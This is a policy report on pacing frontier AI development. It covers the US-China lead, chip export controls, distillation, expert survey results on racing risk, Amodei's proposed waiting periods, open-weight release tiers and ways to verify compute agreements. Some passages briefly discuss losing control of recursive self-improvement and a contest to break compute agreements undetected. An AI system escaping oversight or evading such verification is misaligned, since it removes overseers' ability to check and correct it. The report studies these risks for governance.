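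The reply about chips is much better. According to Epoch AI, the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. China therefore generates roughly 14 times as much electricity per unit of AI computing as the United States, and more electricity would not help until it had more chips. Qian's conclusion that electricity matters little for pacing is right for a slowdown of a year or two. Over five or ten years, Chinese chip production could grow while American towns kept blocking data centres, and electricity could then matter a great deal.

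**Data.** The Chinese state collects enormous amounts of information about its citizens, and Chinese companies can use the foreign internet while foreigners have less access to China's. Qian answers that developers in both countries first train on much the same public internet, only about 1.1% of which is in Chinese. Platforms such as WeChat keep outsiders from collecting their content, and Chinese companies have little incentive to share data. She also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the first stage of training fell from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to a projected 7% in late 2026. Later stages need specialised material, such as difficult tasks with reliable scoring, which surveillance footage does not provide.

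The drop from 67% to 7% exaggerates the change. If the companies' total computing grew tenfold, the first stage would still use slightly more computing than before. The owner of a closed platform can also train on its own data even if nobody else can. But the distillation figures support Qian's conclusion. If Anthropic's count is right, Alibaba put a great deal of work into copying Claude, which would have been strange if it already had better data of its own.

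Qian argues more broadly that most evidence about the size of the lead would not dispel the fear of losing to China. Sacks, for example, recommended the same policy before and after K3. Supporters of tighter controls can be equally hard to satisfy if they never name a lead that would be long enough. But someone could reject the six claims and still want a large lead. A person who thinks a Chinese victory would be catastrophic may reasonably refuse to risk even a small chance of it, but would need to compare that chance with the danger of going too fast.

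### What experts think about racing

A large survey gives some idea of how dangerous specialists think the race is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasoning and can then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. It recruited 272 AI experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 finished.

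The experts estimated how much harm 24 risks would do by 2030, with each expert assessing only the risks in their own field. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once assuming that companies and governments would carry on as they were, and once assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

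One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", meaning that developers or states race for advantage and become more likely to release unsafe systems. It tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | Chance with practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (95% interval: 12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

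The experts thought that practical efforts would remove more than half of the risk from competitive dynamics, compared with a little over two-fifths for the other two risks. Saeri and colleagues caution that the largest reductions may have occurred partly because some risks started higher. That doesn't explain this difference, because the risk from competitive dynamics started lower than the other two and was still expected to fall by about as many percentage points.

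There are several reasons to treat the figures with caution. The participants were specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than other experts, and 79% of them came from Europe or North America. Specialists also tend to give higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting. The survey described the practical efforts only briefly, so one expert may have imagined an international treaty while another imagined better testing inside companies. The experts also answered before K3, the June order and the pauses of 2026.

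The study also doesn't show whether a government should slow down alone. Its second scenario assumes that organisations and governments in general make an effort, so the 7% is not an estimate of the risk that would remain if American companies became careful and Chinese companies did not. Supporters of pacing can cite the study as evidence that racing is dangerous, but opponents can accept all its numbers and still insist that China would take the lead.

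Beliefs about China affect politics even when they are wrong. Senators who expect voters to punish them for letting China win may reject a safety law even if the United States leads by enough to pass it and stay ahead. Better benchmarks for measuring the lead might then not be enough, and the law's supporters would also have to change the senators' minds.

Opinion polls can help politicians estimate support for an AI slowdown if the questions specify its terms. Someone who wants AI companies to slow down may answer differently when told that Chinese companies would carry on, and differently again if the slowdown would shorten the United States' lead by two months rather than eliminate it. Polls can't be used to predict how quickly Moonshot would catch up.

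## Proposals for commitments that not everyone joins

Supporters of slowing AI down have moved from general appeals to specific plans. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to the US government. They asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning development in which AI does the research. The signatories wanted the ability to slow down but didn't propose when or how to use it.

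The Institute for Progress, or IFP, points out in its 23 recommendations that this request could cover very different policies. It suggests five criteria for choosing among them. A policy should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear
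- avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies

The criterion about cautious companies and countries is the hardest to meet when some developers do not join. Whether a plan meets it depends on whom it binds, what outsiders gain and whether anyone can check compliance. It also depends on what the plan still achieves once people can download a model as dangerous as those it restricts.

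### Limits on American companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check both how it trains models and the finished products. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI followed.

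Amodei's outline for a law, published on 30 November, is more demanding. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describes its five rules:

- Companies would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models.
- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
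- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones.
- Regulators could stop a company from training or using a model if its capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not kept up.

The wait would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps to build the next. Suppose each generation of models does all the research for its successor, and a generation takes 180 days. A 90-day wait would stretch this to 270 days, slowing progress to two-thirds of its former speed. If AI had already shortened a generation to 30 days, the same wait would slow progress to a quarter of its former speed.

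| Time per generation without a wait | Speed with a 14-day wait | Speed with a 60-day wait | Speed with a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 93% | 75% | 67% |
| 30 days | 68% | 33% | 25% |

A fixed wait therefore has its largest effect if research becomes much faster. A 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations a year, however fast its models worked. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could continue the research during the wait. A company might also avoid the rule by constantly updating one model instead of finishing a new one, so the law would need to define a new model carefully. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, which would hardly slow a company that takes six months to develop each generation.

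Chinese companies could ignore the 90-day wait and might gain from it. If an American company sold its new model during that time, a Chinese laboratory with an account could use the model for research before its maker could. Congress could prevent this by delaying the release as well.

Opinions differ on whether American companies can withstand such a handicap. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway,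 he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

Much of this disagreement is about how long safety research will take. A seven-month lead might allow a year or so of delay if the followers depend heavily on the leaders, but probably not many years. Limits on American companies could achieve much of what Amodei wants if he is right that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but if Lifland is right, they could at most allow time for negotiations.

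Blocking a model to prevent misuse achieves little once the weights of a comparable model are public. The wait is still useful, because it is meant to stop a company from losing control of its own research.

IFP thinks the United States could enforce domestic limits today through the threat of legal action, without new technology. Regulators would still have to discover violations. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that companies could game the risk assessments. He also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Nathan Lambert argued in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, which would make capability limits hard to enforce. Counting the days in a waiting period is easier, though regulators would still have to decide which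 models it covers.

How much slowing down costs a company also depends on what it does with the staff and chips this frees. IFP proposes setting danger thresholds in advance. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips from the riskiest automated research to safety work, or to serving customers and developing new uses for AI. A company that did this could keep earning money while it slowed down.

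### Critics of industry-led pacing

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, but doesn't trust AI companies to police themselves. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's public offering. It also criticises Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to supervisors inside banks, because bank supervisors get their influence from the government's power to impose serious penalties, and METR has no such backing.

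This objection is strong against the voluntary part of the September plan but weaker against the November outline, under which regulators could block a model. Amodei now also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with the new rules.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* makes a different objection, that expensive rules would protect large companies from new competitors. Start-ups would find it harder than Anthropic does to afford evaluators and risk assessments. A law that covered only frontier models would spare most start-ups these costs, but not those that tried to catch up. The article also questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator.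 A contract that large gives an evaluator a reason to please its client, so it would be better if someone other than the AI company chose and paid the evaluator.

Other critics think pacing is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. A ban would end the debate over speed inside the United States, but it would not bind the same foreign developers.

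### Antitrust law and an exchange for open weights

Amodei's second step requires rivals to make agreements with each other, which American competition law restricts. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or simply limit output, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

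If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to develop models more slowly, a court could treat the agreement as a limit on output under antitrust law, and a safety justification would probably not be an adequate defense. The companies would face much less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable, but that wouldn't necessarily slow development. Existing antitrust exemptions offer only partial protection. Embedded evaluators avoid the problem because each company can admit them without consulting its rivals. A limit set by law could also avoid it, since the companies would be obeying the government rather than agreeing with each other.

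Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. IFP supports a narrow exemption, a safe harbour for companies that share information about threats such as distillation. It would build on 2014 guidance that protects companies when they share cybersecurity warnings. Sharing a list of fraudulent accounts is much easier to defend than agreeing when to train the next model.

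Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour that would let companies cooperate on safety and against theft and distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute believes developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are too irregular to plan around. It also considers the Chinese models a security risk, citing a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics such as Tibet.

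The exchange would bind only companies that wanted the safe harbour. It would be easy to check whether they had published, but harder to judge the risk evaluations. Chinese companies could download the American weights and build on them, which would partly undo the cooperation against distillation that American companies got in return.

The institute accepts that the range of suitable models may be narrow. A model must be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. For some skills, there may be no model that meets all three conditions. IFP estimates that Chinese organisations will be able to widely deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. An American open-weight model that beat that model at everything would also be better at hacking, so evaluators would have good reason to reject the American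 one.

Companies could instead try to publish models that are better at ordinary work and worse at hacking, but this would be difficult because both depend on many of the same general skills. A schedule would also pressure evaluators to approve a model by its release date. The exchange does well on IFP's criteria of spreading AI and keeping a few companies from gaining too much power, but it relies on evaluators to prevent irreversible mistakes.

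### Testing every capable model

A government can also regulate every model on its market, wherever the developer is. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, and offering a free download can count. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and the exemptions for open-source models no longer apply. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can demand that it withdraw the model.

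This covers some important outsiders. The largest Chinese training run is about twice the threshold by Epoch AI's estimate, while South Korea's A.X K1 is well below it. A foreign developer might try to avoid its duties by forbidding Europeans to use its model. But under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that still builds the model into a product for the European market takes on those duties. That should discourage a bank or a software firm from using an untested model, but it won't stop a criminal from downloading one.

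The Commission has much less power over a developer with no business in Europe, or over copies of a model that people already have. The threshold may also go out of date. IFP notes that the efficiency of training may be improving at least tenfold a year. At that rate, if a model takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, a model with the same abilities would take only 10²⁴ next year and would fall below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a smaller model as risky, but only after it notices the danger.

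Governments can test an open-weight model without its developer's permission, as CAISI does with Chinese models, but a test after publication can only warn defenders. To prevent a dangerous release, someone with authority over the developer has to require the test beforehand. For most of the strongest open-weight models, that is the Chinese government, which could use its proposed export licences to require such tests if it wanted to.

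The same danger limit would affect open and closed models differently. A tester could reasonably count a closed model's filters as protection, but not an open-weight model's refusals, so two equally capable models could get different results. This puts open-weight developers at a disadvantage, but it reflects a real difference in risk.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes warns that restricted users will go elsewhere. This is a serious objection to strict testing by only some countries. If European regulators block a careful developer's model and its users switch to an untested foreign one, the developer loses customers and nobody becomes safer. IFP's criterion about cautious companies and countries is meant to prevent this. One remedy is to give legitimate users supervised access to models that fail a test for public release.

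### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think-tank, propose supervised access. Their plan would let developers publish most models openly but restrict those that cross a danger threshold. Researchers with suitable credentials could download some restricted models, as they already can with sensitive medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they can use a model without getting its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any kind of open release.

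AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests with experts on particular dangers. The centre suggests learning from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose scientific board regularly assesses how new technology affects the chemical weapons treaty. Experts may still disagree. Reports on biological misuse by the US National Academies and by RAND both concluded that AI could not yet create a biological threat by itself, but RAND presented the danger as much more urgent.

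The tiers would be voluntary until governments made them law. Developers who did not follow them could win users by publishing what participating developers held back. Özcan and colleagues describe an early example from 2025, when Anthropic applied extra caution to Claude Opus 4 because of possible weapons risks, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that beat Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not test weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but there was no common standard for comparing their risks.

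Regulators could repeat the tests to verify that a developer had put a model in the right tier. It would be harder to ensure that everyone with a restricted copy kept it secure. If one of 500 approved researchers leaked the weights, the model would in effect move to the open tier. A sandbox avoids this risk, but researchers often want the weights so that they can alter the model freely, which a sandbox prevents.

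Once an outsider publishes comparable weights, the safety institutes must choose between a moving and a fixed baseline, as developers do when they judge marginal risk. One compromise would be to give researchers easier access to the restricted model but keep it off public websites, so that the careful developer's release does not make the next, slightly more dangerous one look normal.

Better technical safeguards could move more models into the open tier. Özcan and colleagues mention Tampering Attack Resistance, which is meant to make safeguards harder to remove, and machine unlearning, which is meant to erase dangerous knowledge after training. Both were at an early stage in 2025, so developers shouldn't count on them when deciding how to release a model.

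### Lengthening the American lead

Amodei wants to slow American companies down and also to lengthen their lead over China. According to thezvi, he supports three bills in Congress. The MATCH Act would require the administration to close gaps in the controls on chip-making equipment, either by agreement with allies or alone. The AI OVERWATCH Act would write into law limits on exporting the best chips, and the Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where chips are.

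IFP estimates that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China but has access to only ten times as much. The gap in access is smaller because China gets American chips through legal sales, smuggling and cloud rental, and because some foundries may make chips for Chinese front companies. Tighter controls could raise the tenfold advantage to well over a hundredfold. Together with measures against distillation, they might extend the American lead in AI from about eight months to more than two years.

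That total is consistent with the institute's earlier estimate that each doubling of computing power adds 3.25 months to the lead. Going from 10 to 100 times takes 3.3 doublings, which adds almost 11 months. IFP adds about seven more for stopping distillation, and together these bring an eight-month lead to roughly 26 months. But the seven months from stopping distillation might not give American companies any more time to slow down, because stopping it would also make Chinese progress less dependent on theirs.

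These measures bind outsiders without their consent, so they do well on the criterion of not disadvantaging cautious countries. But they don't require American companies to spend the extra time on caution. They also do nothing about weights that are already public, although a shortage of chips limits how many copies of a large model someone can run.

The main objection is that trying to hold China back makes an agreement with it harder. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers". Chinese officials could reasonably ask why they should accept limits proposed by a country that is trying to keep them behind.

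The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* supports this objection with a formal model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Two players each choose whether to race or pause. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control of AI and whether the prize is real. The model has four outcomes:

| Outcome | What the players do |
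|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will race |
| Preemption | Both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower rushes to catch up |

The article argues that Amodei expects Subversion and tries to prevent it by restricting chips. In the model, Subversion ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse, and having fewer chips doesn't change that view. Telling Beijing more about dangerous incidents in American laboratories could therefore help, especially since Chinese experts expect the Americans to run into new dangers first. Restricting chips would still slow the follower down, which matters to a leader that has paused.

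IFP argues that a longer lead would strengthen the American position in negotiations. That is plausible if the United States is willing to relax some export controls in exchange for limits on Chinese development. Amodei instead wants the United States to seek coordination while "holding the line on export controls", which would rule out its most valuable concession.

### An agreement between the United States and China

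An agreement between these two countries would cover almost every developer near the frontier. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei's September essay describes four levels of cooperation, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, inspired by the SALT agreements that limited American and Soviet missiles.

The first official steps are much smaller. When Xi visited the United States in September 2026, the two governments announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei still credits the White House only with setting up the hotline and encouraging further cooperation. A hotline could help each side understand an accident before it becomes a crisis, but it does not limit what AI systems anyone builds.

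IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare shared guidelines for automating AI research and to discuss which verification methods each side would accept. It cites the Seoul commitments as a precedent because companies from both countries signed them. That precedent suggests companies may be willing to sign shared guidelines, but Zhipu's record makes it less clear that they would comply.

Verification is the main technical obstacle. Satellites can help count missile launchers, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. The New Indian Express compares this to the 1963 nuclear test ban, which covered explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left out underground tests because countries could not reliably detect them from a distance.

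IFP describes four ways to verify what a known data centre is doing without exposing its secrets:

| Method | How it works | A likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Metering | Devices record signals such as power use, which suggest what kind of work the chips are doing | Reinforcement learning may resemble serving customers, because the model spends much of its time generating answers in both |
| Mechanisms inside chips | Secure hardware confirms certain facts about how a chip is used | Older chips lack it, and the other side may distrust its maker |
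| Spot checks | A trusted system repeats a small sample of the work to see whether it matches what the operator declared | A small sample can miss a brief violation |
| AI inspectors | An AI system examines secret information, reports only whether the operator broke the agreement, and then has its memory wiped | Both sides must trust the same AI system |

None of these is ready for use, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them. IFP therefore proposes a consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, that would provide hardware for experiments, offer prizes and build a fully verifiable data centre. In one proposed contest, teams would receive small computer clusters and make mock agreements about how to use them. A team could win a prize by breaking an agreement undetected or by proving that another team had done so. This would be a good test because the teams,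 like real governments, would have strong reasons to cheat.

Even perfect inspections of declared data centres would miss secret ones. IFP proposes that intelligence agencies look for these using satellite and infrared images and records of chip sales. American chip controls could help. If nearly all AI chips came from American companies, their sales records would show where most of the world's AI computing was. Those records will become less complete as Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers produce more chips. IFP warns that without better tools, pacing could become a euphemism for pausing, since it is easier to check that a data centre has shut down than that it is obeying a limit.

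The two governments could start by promising not to publish the weights of models above an agreed level of danger. This promise would be easier to observe because publishing weights is a public act, so each side would quickly notice if the other broke it. Like the 1963 treaty, it would cover only what others can see. It would not slow secret development, but it would directly address the argument that restraint is pointless because someone else will publish the same thing. It would also have to cover leaks and theft, because weights can become public without any government or company choosing to publish them.

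An agreement between the United States and China would lose some of its value as other countries caught up. If training becomes ten times more efficient every year, a country with a sixteenth of the computing power needed to train Grok 4 could train an equivalent model after about 15 months. The United States and China would then have to bring more countries into the agreement or accept that it had only gained them time.

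### What middle powers could do

Countries without frontier developers still control resources that frontier developers need. The White House claims that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to IFP. If that is true, Thai rules could have covered the training run, which an American testing law could not have reached. A host country could require large compute customers to identify themselves, assess the risks of a training run or accept metering. Customers might move elsewhere if only one country did this, so several hosts would need to act together.

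The Netherlands and Japan make advanced chip-making equipment, and Taiwan and South Korea have the leading foundries. Their governments could make cooperation with American export controls conditional on safety rules that also apply to American companies. That would answer the complaint that the controls only protect an American advantage. It would take courage, though, because these governments depend on the United States for their defence.

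The EU can use access to its market as leverage, and many smaller countries can contribute expertise. IFP wants countries with national AI institutes to develop common guidelines and verification methods, and to include China in the effort. The institutes' priorities may be hard to combine. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that Britain's institute focused on frontier safety and Singapore's on how people use AI. Still, a government that both Washington and Beijing trusted could supply inspectors, or run tests that neither would accept from the other.

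Middle powers also publish their own models. The developers of A.X K1, Falcon and Apertus could adopt tiered release now without giving up much, because their models are unlikely to cross a danger threshold soon. They would gain experience with the tests and could press Chinese and American companies to follow the same rules. If they wait until their models are more capable, they will have more to lose by holding one back.
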